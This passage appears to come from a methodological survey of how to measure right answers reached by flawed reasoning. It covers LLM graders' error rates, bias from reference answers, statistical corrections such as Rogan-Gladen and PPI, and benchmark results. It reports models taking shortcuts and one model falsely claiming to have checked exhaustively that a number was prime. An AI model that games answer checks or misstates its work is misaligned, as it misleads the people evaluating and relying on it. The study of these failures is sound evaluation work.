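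Removing the disputed items would help some models more than others. GPT-5 gave full marks to about 484 of the 1,001 VAIR solutions. Even if these included all 228 with a missing step, it would still have passed at least 256 of the other 773, or 33%. Claude Fable 5 passed only about 166, and all nine models did poorly on missing steps, so solutions with missing steps could account for most of its failures.

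The right score for a shuffled solution is also debatable, because every statement in it may be true. But the rule here was clear, since one of the examples gave a shuffled solution a 1. A grader that gave a 3 did not follow the instructions, even if they were stricter than usual.

Missing-premise errors are the hardest to defend as acceptable, because the solution has made up a number that it needs and the question no longer gives. Three open models, GPT-oss-20B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B, caught only 63% to 73% of these errors. The usual explanation of the bias, that a grader solves the problem and matches the answer, does not explain these misses well, because the problem cannot be solved without the missing number. Some of the failures on VAIR are therefore probably due to inattention to the question.

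### Giving the grader the right answer

Many evaluators include the reference answer in the grading prompt. Yeadon and colleagues tested whether this helps a grader check reasoning. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from HLE. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, two language models labelled all 237 through a structured debate, and the lead author decided the final labels without seeing which group had proposed each label. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error in the reasoning.

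Eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded each solution with and without the reference answer. When they had the reference answer, they were told in the prompt that it was known to be correct, but also that a right answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.

| | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, all solutions | 63.7% | 79.6% |
| Balanced accuracy, solutions with right answers only | 58.6% | 59.7% |

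Showing graders the answer produced a large overall gain, but most of it came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points. Among the 24 solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning, the share flagged fell by 8.3 points (95% interval, −19.6 to +3.0). This small sample does not establish that showing the answer makes graders worse on these solutions, but there is no sign that it helps.

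Overall balanced accuracy can be misleading. A program that flags every solution with a wrong answer and passes the rest would catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions (77.6%) and pass all the clean ones, for a balanced accuracy of 88.8%. That is higher than the average grader's score, even when graders are given the correct answer. Yet the program never reads the reasoning, and it misses every flawed solution that has a right answer.

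The team also gave seven of the graders false reference answers for 82 solutions with wrong answers, presenting each solution's own answer as the correct one. The share of solutions flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true reference and 38.9 points lower than with no reference. In 98 of the 177 cases where a grader had found the exact first error without a reference, it passed the same solution when given the false one.

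In the opposite test, the graders saw clean solutions alongside a wrong reference answer presented as correct, and the share flagged rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the grader blamed a step in the middle of the solution, where the final labels showed no error. A specific-sounding complaint is therefore not good evidence that a grader found a flaw. Strong graders were vulnerable too. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong-answer solutions when it had no reference answer, but only 19% when it had a false one that matched the solution's answer. HLE has a good number of wrong reference answers, so this could also happen by accident.

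Few of the 24 right-but-flawed solutions were seriously wrong. In eight, the error was in an abandoned attempt or the model later corrected it. Seven contained a false side remark, and seven contained a calculation error that did not affect the answer. Only two lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one, the question was whether a mute lowers a certain resonance *frequency* of a violin. The model argued that it lowers the *amplitude*, then gave the right answer, "down". The study shows clearly that graders rely on the reference answer, but it provides little evidence of how often they miss faults this serious.

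### Choosing how to run a grader

A grader that labels validity should normally not see the reference answer. It doesn't need the answer, because a program has already checked correctness for the other label. If the evaluator also wants to know where the error is, the grader can give a verdict first and see the answer afterwards. In the study by Yeadon and colleagues, graders who worked in this order located the exact first error in 41.8% of flawed solutions, compared with 37.9% when they had the answer from the start and 26.1% when they never saw it. But after seeing the answer, graders also withdrew some correct flags from solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning. The evaluator should therefore keep the first verdict as the validity label and use the second only to locate errors.

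Withholding the reference answer does not fully remove a grader's bias toward accepting reasoning that reaches the right answer, because a capable grader can solve the problem itself and compare its answer with the solution's. It helps to include some solutions with right answers and known flaws in their reasoning, as in VAIR, and to report the grader's sensitivity on those separately.

It is less clear whether a model may grade its own solutions. Yeadon and colleagues compared how often Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught errors in solutions from their own model family and from others. The differences were small and changed direction between conditions, but the samples were too small to detect a difference of less than about 20 points.

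In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models write outputs to a specification and then judge whether the outputs met it. In one test, a model had to give a right answer with a wrong reason and later judge its own work. Average agreement was 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a model often disagreed with itself about reasoning it had made wrong on purpose. Higher agreement was not necessarily better, because across all the tests the more consistent models also tended to repeat more of the medical mistakes that physicians had identified. A model's approval of its own solution is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning is valid, and a grader from another developer is safer.

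Several verdicts can be better than one, depending on how the evaluator combines them. *AdvancedMathBench* trained a grader and ran it eight times on each proof, accepting the proof only if all eight runs passed it. On 94 proofs kept out of training, sensitivity rose from 77.0% to 85.0%, while specificity fell from 81.4% to 79.4%.

These small changes also show that the eight runs were far from independent. If they had been, almost every invalid proof would have failed at least one run, but only about 19% of the valid ones (0.814^8) would have passed all eight. Instead, the runs mostly repeated the same verdict, right or wrong. Running the same model more times does little to catch errors it consistently misses. Different models may miss different errors, which is a reason to use a mixed panel of judges, as Ren and colleagues did. If the judges vote by majority, however, an error that only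 one of them notices will still pass.

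## Correcting a measured rate for grader error

Every grader misses some flaws and flags some valid solutions, so the share of right answers it flags is not the share with flawed reasoning. An evaluator who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can estimate the true share from the flagged share.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 right answers have flawed reasoning, and that a grader catches 80% of flawed solutions and passes 90% of valid ones. It correctly flags 80 solutions but also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 valid ones. The flagged rate is 17%, although the true rate is 10%. In general, if *p* is the true rate and *q* is the flagged rate:

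*q* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the estimator gives (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10, which is the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to results graded by a language model.

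The denominator is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags at random. If the denominator is 0.2, a one-percentage-point error in the flagged rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate.

Missed flaws and false alarms cancel out at one particular true rate:

Break-even rate = (1 − specificity) / [(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − specificity)]

This grader's errors cancel out when 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%, of right answers have flawed reasoning. It overcounts flawed reasoning when the true rate is lower and undercounts it when the true rate is higher.

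### The judge panel in the solution-hacking study

Ren and colleagues published enough counts to try the formula on a real grader. Their judges apply the tested-ability rule, so "flawed" here means that a solution replaces the reasoning under test with a shortcut.

The team began with a single auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used its verdicts to choose 300 solutions for experts to label, 107 flagged and 193 passed. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the solutions to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. Claude Opus 4.7 audited the ones Gemini had written. The 21 experts had PhDs in the relevant field and did not know the auditor's verdicts.

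The team used 180 of the labels to revise the grading prompt and choose the judges, and kept 120 for a final test. The resulting panel uses a majority vote of the same three models. GPT-5.2 uses an earlier version of the prompt because it flagged far too many solutions under the stricter wording. When one of the three models wrote the solution, only the other two vote, and both must vote to flag it.

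The panel agreed with the experts on 75.7% of the solutions used for development and 75.0% of the test solutions, so there is no sign that the team overfitted the prompt to the labels. The pooled counts, which add up to 293 rather than 300, are:

| | Panel flags | Panel passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts: flawed** | 63 | 40 | 103 |
| **Experts: valid** | 32 | 158 | 190 |
| **Total** | 95 | 198 | 293 |

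The panel's sensitivity is 63/103, or 61.2%, and its specificity is 158/190, or 83.2%. It flagged 32.4% of the solutions, which the formula corrects to 35.2%, the same as the experts' rate. This match only checks the arithmetic, because the error rates come from the same solutions.

Some of the misses show why auditing is hard. In one solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The original auditor believed it, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number is 23² × 1,867.

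### Are the published rates lower bounds?

Ren and colleagues point out that the panel missed 40 flawed solutions but wrongly flagged only 32 valid ones, and conclude that all their reported rates are lower bounds. The difference is small. If both kinds of mistake were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 32 would occur by chance about four times in ten.

A bigger problem is that the balance between missed flaws and false flags depends on how many solutions are flawed. With these error rates, the two cancel out when about 30% of solutions are flawed, just below the 35% that the experts found in the sample. If only 10% were flawed, the same panel would flag about 21%.

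The table below applies the formula to several flagged rates. The corrected figures are not in the paper but follow from its counts.

| Flagged rate | Where it comes from | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | All solutions to easy problems | −33% |
| 8.2% | Right answers, lowest model | −19% |
| 16.8% | Panel's false-alarm rate | 0% |
| 30% | Break-even rate | 30% |
| 44.1% | Right answers, highest model | 61% |

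A negative share of flawed solutions is impossible. With a false-alarm rate of 16.8%, the panel would flag more than 8.2% of solutions even if all of them were valid. The small number of expert labels isn't a good explanation, because an ordinary 95% interval for the false-alarm rate, about 11% to 22%, lies entirely above 8.2%. The panel's error rates must therefore differ between models and between difficulty levels. On easy problems, it can't have wrongly flagged more than about 2% of all solutions.

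(Software often cuts off impossible values. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend is truncated at 0 and 1, which is sensible for presentation, but an evaluator should look at the untruncated estimate too. A figure of −19% is a useful warning that the error rates do not fit the data, and a reported 0% would hide it.)

The voting rule is one likely reason for the differences between models. All the expert-labelled solutions came from the three models on the panel, so each solution received only two votes and was flagged only if both judges agreed. The study covers eight other models, whose solutions received three votes and were flagged if any two judges agreed. This makes flagging easier, so the panel probably caught more flaws in those models' solutions and raised more false alarms. The size of these effects is unknown because the experts labelled none of those solutions. Ren and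 colleagues were aware of the asymmetry and used a single outside judge instead when they compared successive versions of the same model.

Error rates also differ by subject. These figures use counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Subject | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Break-even rate | Experts' rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 76% | 17% | 41% | 45.9% |
| Physics | 58% | 10% | 19% | 26.5% |
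| Chemistry | 44% | 25% | 30% | 33.0% |

The panel undercounts by only two to four solutions in each of the three subjects. In chemistry, sensitivity + specificity − 1 is just 0.19, so a correction would be very unstable.

### What the enriched sample does to the error rates

The experts' sample contained more flagged solutions than a random sample would have. This was a reasonable way to find enough flawed solutions to study, but it distorts sensitivity and specificity.

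Medical researchers call the problem verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among people with biopsies, the scan seems to have a sensitivity of 91% (50 of 55) and a specificity of 58% (35 of 60). But each biopsied person represents ten people if their scan was normal and 1.33 if it was abnormal. After reweighting, sensitivity is 57% and specificity is 91%.

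The same reweighting is possible for the original Gemini auditor, whose verdicts determined the sample. In physics, it flagged 28 of the 100 solutions that experts labelled, but only about 13% of all physics solutions by the three models. Reweighting lowers its sensitivity from 56% to about 32% and raises its specificity from 82% to about 92%. The break-even rate falls from 29% to about 10%.

This helps the lower-bound claim. Ren and colleagues make a similar correction, which avoids sensitivity and specificity altogether:

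True rate = flagged share × share of flagged solutions that are flawed + passed share × share of passed solutions that are flawed

For the three models, it raises the estimated rate from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. (The published error rates for each subject give only about 33% for mathematics and chemistry, so the higher figures presumably use separate rates for each model.)

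The lower-bound claim is therefore plausible for these three models on hard problems. But the correction is for the single auditor, not the panel, and it covers solutions with wrong answers as well as right ones. It also does not carry over to easy problems. Experts found flaws in about 21% of the hard solutions that the auditor had passed, and the same share on easy problems would imply that about 22% of the easy solutions were flawed, which is hard to believe for elementary textbook questions. The claim is unproven for easy problems and for the other eight models.

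### Error rates for right answers only

The grader error rates used to correct a right-but-flawed rate should be measured only on right answers, because graders tend to miss more flaws when the answer is right. Ren and colleagues do not report error rates for right answers separately.

*Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on 400 flawed solutions from PRM800K, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. The model found the flaw in 93.5% of the solutions with wrong answers and 83% of those with right answers. A gap this size would not change a corrected rate much, but GPT-5's gap in the tests by Sun and colleagues was far larger (at least 97.4% against 51.6%).

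Suppose that 30% of right answers have flawed reasoning, and that a grader like GPT-5 wrongly flags 5% of valid solutions. The grader would flag about 19% of the right answers. An evaluator who corrected this figure using sensitivity measured on wrong answers would get 15%, which is half the true rate and further from it than the uncorrected 19%.

### When flaws are rare

Imran and Bulathwela mainly studied pupils rather than models. They used 20,964 answers with written explanations from Eedi, an online mathematics platform, which experts had sorted by whether the answer was right and whether the reasoning was sound. Of these, 343 (1.6%) were right but rested on a misconception. For example, a pupil might work out (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 and making the result negative "since there are negatives". This gives −3, which is right, but the same method also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8),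 where the right answer is 3. Two of the 15 questions accounted for 71% of these cases, because common mistakes on those questions happened to give the right answer.

Gemini 3 Flash had the best balance of the graders tested, catching 83.6% of the misconceptions behind right answers and passing 94.0% of right answers with sound reasoning. Even so, the paper estimates about 4.3 false alarms for every correct detection.

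That figure seems to apply the 6% false-alarm rate to all other responses, including wrong answers, which a program can identify without a grader. The ratio of false alarms to detections is lower among right answers alone. Of 10,000 responses, about 164 would have right answers but flawed reasoning, and the grader would catch 137 of them. About 6,000 would have right answers and sound reasoning, and the grader would wrongly flag 360 of them. That is 2.6 false alarms per detection, so a teacher who checked every flag would still find nothing wrong nearly three times out of four.

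The flagged rate among right answers would be 8.1%, three times the true rate of 2.7%. The correction formula recovers 2.7%, but only if the specificity is known almost exactly. If the true specificity were 94% but the evaluator assumed 95%, the corrected rate would be 3.9%. Assuming 93% would give 1.4%. To measure specificity that precisely, an evaluator would need human labels for thousands of valid solutions.

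### Combining human and automated labels

A more reliable approach is to have people label a random sample of the same answers that the grader labels, and to use the sample to measure how far off the grader is. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, or PPI. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare several versions, which can all be written as:

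Estimate = human rate + λ × (flagged rate on unlabelled answers − flagged rate on labelled answers)

The human rate is the share of the random sample that people judged flawed. The term in brackets adjusts this rate if the grader flags a larger or smaller share of the other answers than of the sample. The weight λ scales the adjustment. Plain PPI sets λ to 1, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. PPI++ estimates the best value from the labelled sample, so a poor grader gets a small weight.

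With *m* labelled and *n* unlabelled answers, the variance of the estimate is approximately:

*H*/*m* + λ² × *F* × (1/*n* + 1/*m*) − 2λ × *C*/*m*

Here *H* is the human rate times one minus itself, and *F* is the same for the flagged rate. *C* is the share of labelled answers that both the people and the grader flag, minus the product of their two rates. A 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. (For rates near 0% or 100%, Chen and colleagues use a transformation that keeps the interval within bounds.)

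Suppose a model has 1,000 right answers, and experts label a random 200. They find 40 flawed. A grader about as good as the hacking panel flags 24 of those 40 and 27 of the 160 valid ones, a total of 51 (25.5%). It also flags 208 of the other 800 (26%). The methods then give:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader only, uncorrected | 26.0% | 23% to 29% |
| Rogan-Gladen formula | 21.2% | 6% to 36% |
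| Plain PPI | 20.5% | 13% to 28% |
| Human labels only | 20.0% | 14% to 26% |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.29) | 20.1% | 15% to 25% |

The uncorrected rate has the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't account for grader error and excludes the human rate. The Rogan-Gladen interval is very wide because the formula divides by 0.43 and its sensitivity estimate comes from only 40 flawed solutions. Plain PPI is less precise than the human labels alone because it gives a mediocre grader too much weight. PPI++ does slightly better than the human labels alone.

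Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data on people's preferences between two chatbot replies. With human labels for a random 10% of each dataset, 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points for Rogan-Gladen. Each dataset had fewer than 500 comparisons, so there were only 40 to 50 human labels. By the ordinary formula, those labels alone would have given intervals of roughly 23 to 26 points, narrower than with either method. The judges were too weak to add much to the human labels.

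Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for predicting the gain. If *N* is the total number of answers and *r* is the correlation between human and automated labels, *m* human labels are worth about:

*m* / [1 − *r*² × (1 − *m*/*N*)]

In the example, *r*² is 0.16, so the 200 expert labels combined with the automated grades give about the same precision as 229 expert labels alone. The automated grading has reduced the number of solutions the experts need to grade by only 29. With a grader that caught 90% of flaws and passed 95% of valid solutions, the same 200 labels would give the precision of about 434. Arawjo recommends an *r*² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge whose *r*² is below 0.2. For the hacking panel, *r*² is about 0.20 on the experts' sample.

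### Choosing which answers people label

Rogan-Gladen has one advantage over PPI, which fails if flaws are more common in the labelled set than in the answers being evaluated. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan-Gladen still works in that case, provided that the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Evaluators could therefore measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them for every model, but only if those rates don't change from model to model.

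*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with one shared set of error rates can reverse their ranking. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the language model that judged their answers was much worse at judging Gemma's. The shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true difference. This test concerned answers rather than reasoning, but the hacking panel's negative estimates suggest that the panel's error rates also vary between models.

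Evaluators should therefore draw a separate random sample for each model, and for each difficulty level if they report those separately. They also need to keep these solutions separate from the ones they use to improve the grading prompt. Arawjo suggests at least 30 human labels per group and treats 15 as the minimum, but 30 is far too few for rare flaws. If 3% of correct answers have flawed reasoning, a random sample of 30 correct answers will include no flawed solutions about 40% of the time.

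One solution is to sample flagged and passed solutions separately and weight the results by the size of each group, as Ren and colleagues do in their correction. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes software that supports this kind of sampling, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) extends a different correction method to graders whose error rates vary between groups.

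Even then, a few missed flaws can change the estimates a lot. In the pupils' data, the grader would pass about 5,670 right answers out of 10,000 responses. If experts checked 100 of these and found one misconception, the estimated rate among right answers would be 3.1%. If they found none, it would be 2.2%. The grader's estimated sensitivity would change much more, from 71% with one misconception found to 100% with none. An evaluator with few labels is therefore better off estimating the rate directly than estimating sensitivity first.

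All these methods correct the grader towards the human labels. If the experts also overlook flaws, the corrected rate will be too low, and the interval will not reflect this error.

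## Rates found in mathematics and science

Most published rates of flawed reasoning are not corrected for grader error, and each depends on its own grading rule. They are still useful for comparisons within one study, such as between easy and hard problems or between two training methods.

### Early measurements

Minerva was a Google language model with extra training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) scored it on final answers and also checked by hand how often a right answer had incomplete or incorrect reasoning. For the hand check, they read the 62-billion-parameter version's solutions to MATH problems, 20 from each of the benchmark's five difficulty levels.

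| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-but-flawed rate | under 5% | 10% | under 5% | 15% | 30% | 8% |

The average is low because each level is weighted by how often the model answered it correctly, so hard problems count for less. The percentages are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that each comes from 20 right answers. If so, the 30% at level 5 is 6 solutions, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 54%. The model got 27.6% of MATH right, so a rate of 8% would put its joint accuracy at about 25%.

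*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training on feedback about final answers with training on feedback about steps. Feedback on answers was enough to make wrong answers rare, and it needed fewer labels. Making errors in the written steps rare required feedback on the steps or something that approximated it. Which kind of error matters depends on the use. If a program or a user can quickly check the answer, a low rate of wrong answers may be enough. But someone who asks a factual question can hardly rely on the answer without seeing its sources.

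### Solution hacking in eleven models

Ren and colleagues had their panel of judges assess 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition-level or HLE questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They again used the tested-ability rule, so "flawed" means the solution took a shortcut.

| Model | Final-answer accuracy | Right-but-flawed rate | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
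| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

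GPT-5.5 is 1.2 points ahead of Kimi-K3 on final answers, but Kimi-K3 is 3.7 points ahead on joint accuracy because the panel flagged 11% of Kimi-K3's correct answers and 21% of GPT-5.5's. Gemini 3.1 Pro moves from fifth place on final answers to second on joint accuracy.

These changes in rank are less certain than they appear. Each model answered roughly 330 problems, so each joint accuracy has a 95% interval of about ±5 percentage points. The total of 3,528 is not a multiple of eleven, which suggests that the scores exclude missing responses. If missing responses counted as wrong answers, Kimi-K3, which did not respond to 7.2% of the problems, would have a joint accuracy of about 38.7%, just above GPT-5.5's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did not respond to 22.7%, would drop to about 27%. Gemini's low rate may partly reflect the different voting rule for panel members.

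Ren and colleagues write that the right-but-flawed rate rises steeply as models get weaker. The two weakest models fit that pattern, although GPT-4.1's rate of 44.1% represents only about 15 of 34 right answers. The other nine models show no clear trend. For example, GPT-5.2 solved less than half as many problems as GPT-5.5 but had a slightly lower rate.

Weaker models took more shortcuts if solutions with wrong answers are included. The panel flagged shortcuts in 60.4% of all GPT-4.1's solutions and 22.0% of GPT-5.5's. But only about 7% of GPT-4.1's flagged solutions had the right answer. The published rates imply that about 43% of Claude Opus 4.7's flagged solutions did, slightly more than among its unflagged solutions.

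### Difficulty, subject and model version

The flagged rates by difficulty also count wrong answers, so they are not right-but-flawed rates.

| Solutions | Easy problems | Competition-level problems | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.2% | 28.3% | 37.4% |
| Mathematics | 0.5% | 38.3% | 41.3% |
| Physics | 2.0% | 15.9% | 26.9% |
| Chemistry | 3.9% | 32.5% | 39.4% |
| Strongest current model in each family | 2.2% | 16.1% | 26.3% |

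The easy problems come from textbooks and the two lowest levels of MATH, and their 603 solutions are separate from the 3,528. All 603 came from leading models, whereas the other two columns include weak models such as GPT-4.1. This difference explains part of the rise. The rise is smaller but still large in the last row, which leaves out the older and weaker models.

The form of the answer may also affect the flagged rate. PHYBench is among the hardest benchmarks in the study but had the lowest rate, 16%, compared with 42% for HLE mathematics. Ren and colleagues suggest that a whole number or the name of a compound is easier to guess and check than a formula. In one mathematics problem, a model had to find the longest round trip through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. It stated a formula as "known", checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted 1,038.

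Most shortcuts in physics (66%) were guessed formulas, and most in chemistry (60%) were guessed answers. Numerical search, enumeration and pattern guessing made up about 25% of the shortcuts in mathematics but no more than 7% in the other subjects. These categories are rough, since an expert and the study's first automated auditor chose the same one only 48% of the time when both flagged a solution.

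The study also compared successive versions of three model families on 289 problems, using one outside judge for each family. Judges differ in strictness, so results in the table can be compared only within a row.

| Family | Flagged share of all solutions, oldest version to newest |
|---|---|
| GPT (5.1, 5.2, 5.4) | 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0% |
| Gemini Pro (2.5, 3, 3.1) | 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4% |
| Claude Opus (4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8) | 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2% |

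Claude Opus 4.8 is the exception to the downward trend, and every judge the team tried confirmed this. In the main set of 3,528 solutions, the panel flagged 38.2% of Opus 4.8's solutions, up from 20.9% for Opus 4.7. But the right-but-flawed rate rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Multiplying that rate by accuracy shows that flagged right answers fell from about 9% of Opus 4.7's solutions to about 8% of Opus 4.8's, so the whole increase was in shortcuts that led to wrong answers. An evaluator who looked only at right answers would have missed most of the change.

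### Inequalities and finance

Sheng and colleagues turned inequality proofs into questions with a checkable final answer. For each of the 200 test problems in their benchmark, IneqMath, a model must find either the best constant in an inequality or the sign that belongs between two expressions.

For example, a problem might ask for the largest *C* such that *a* + *b* ≥ *C*√(*ab*) for all positive *a* and *b*. Setting *a* = *b* = 1 shows that *C* cannot be more than 2. The right answer is 2, but this one case does not show that 2 works for every *a* and *b*. Under the strict rule, a solution that stops there has the right answer but flawed reasoning.

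The team tested 29 models. OpenAI's o1 had a joint accuracy of 8.0%, which did not change when the team raised the model's token limit from 5,000 to 40,000. The newer o3 levelled off at about 31%. The largest gap was for a model whose joint accuracy was 65.5 points lower than its final-answer accuracy. Since final-answer accuracy cannot exceed 100%, at least 65.5% of that model's right answers failed the reasoning check.

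Two features of the benchmark raise the rate. Just over half of the problems are multiple choice with six options, so a blind guess is right about one time in six. A solution must also pass all four reasoning graders, and the arithmetic-error grader matched human labels on only 71% of the solutions used to test it.

In finance, *FinChain* (2025) generates problems from short computer programs that also calculate every intermediate step. It covers 58 topics, such as compound interest. *A model can land the right financial answer and botch every step* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the university behind the benchmark, describes the scoring. A program aligns the model's steps with the reference steps, even if the model has split one step into three. A step earns credit only if its meaning matches and its number is within 5%. The final score combines these step scores with the correctness of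 the answer.

GPT-5-mini scored 67.17 and GPT-5 scored 66.57, the two highest scores among 26 models. Both scores are blends that give partial credit to a right answer with bad steps, so neither is a joint accuracy. A valid solution that took a different route from the reference could also lose points. On 200 questions that people checked by hand, GPT-5-mini got 80.5% fully correct. That is closer to a joint accuracy, but calculating how often right answers had flawed reasoning would also require the share of those 200 with a right final answer.

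### When the idea is right and the output is wrong

ConceptARC is a set of puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) had three models state the rule as well as produce the grid. People then labelled each rule as intended, unintended (it fits the examples but misses the concept) or incorrect.

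In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the colours that appeared least often, sorted them by code number and took the one with the second-smallest number. This method fitted the examples and gave the right output. A strict step-by-step check could pass that solution, but the tested-ability rule would fail it.

When the models received the grids as text, about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The comparison with people is uncertain because the team could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended, the figure for people would be about 26%. People also saw the grids as pictures, so they had no code numbers to sort.

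When the models received pictures instead, the mismatch mostly went the other way:

| Model | Intended rule | Right grid |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 40.0% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.4% | 6.9% |

Gemini found the intended rule on 23.5% of the puzzles but applied it successfully on at most 5.8%, so it produced a wrong grid in at least three-quarters of the cases where it had found the rule. For example, the models often misjudged the size of a grid in a picture. Final-answer accuracy overstated the models' ability to find the intended rule when they read text and understated it when they read pictures.

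These labels are fairly reliable for this kind of work, with an average kappa of 0.70 between pairs of annotators. But a model's approach to a single puzzle often changed between runs. Its rule got the same label in all three runs on only about 55% of the puzzles, although the overall rates hardly changed.

*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* used a model to judge the reasoning in 480 attempts at ConceptARC puzzles. In 38% of them, either the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed, or the answer was wrong but the reasoning was sound. Because the figure combines both cases, it could describe a model that guesses well or one that understands the puzzles but makes mistakes in its answers.

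Evaluators can also look for narrow rules without reading the reasoning. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, gave models ten test grids for each puzzle, since a rule that works on one grid by coincidence is likely to fail on another. The most accurate model got 63.5% of grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Failing a puzzle doesn't prove that a model had the wrong rule, since a model that knew the rule but erred on 13% of grids would get all ten right only about a quarter of the time.

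### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

| Evaluation | What counts as flawed | Share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva on MATH | Incomplete or incorrect reasoning | Right answers | 8% |
| Eleven models on hard science problems | A shortcut replaces the tested skill | Right answers | 8.2% to 44.1% |
| The same models on HLE | A shortcut replaces the tested skill | All solutions | 37.4% |
| IneqMath, most affected model | Any of four kinds of flaw | Right answers | At least 65.5% |
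| ConceptARC as text, three models | An unintended or incorrect rule | Right grids | About 19% to 27% |

An average of these rates would not describe any model under any rule. Even the two 8% figures have little in common. Minerva's comes from people who read its solutions to school competition problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's comes from two language models that checked its solutions to much harder problems for shortcuts.

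The choice of problems can also affect how often flawed reasoning is found. Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems that a small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with valid reasoning. On these problems, they found flaws in the reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 (48%). Because the problems tend to produce flawed solutions, they are useful for comparing the two models, but o4-mini's 48% is a poor guide to how often it reasons badly on ordinary problems.

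### Why more attempts raise the rate

Researchers often let a model try each problem many times. Pass@N counts a problem as solved if at least one of N attempts has the right answer. If *v* is the chance that an attempt is right with valid reasoning, *f* is the chance that it is right with flawed reasoning, and the attempts are independent, then:

- Chance of at least one right answer = 1 − (1 − *v* − *f*)^N
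- Chance of at least one right answer with valid reasoning = 1 − (1 − *v*)^N

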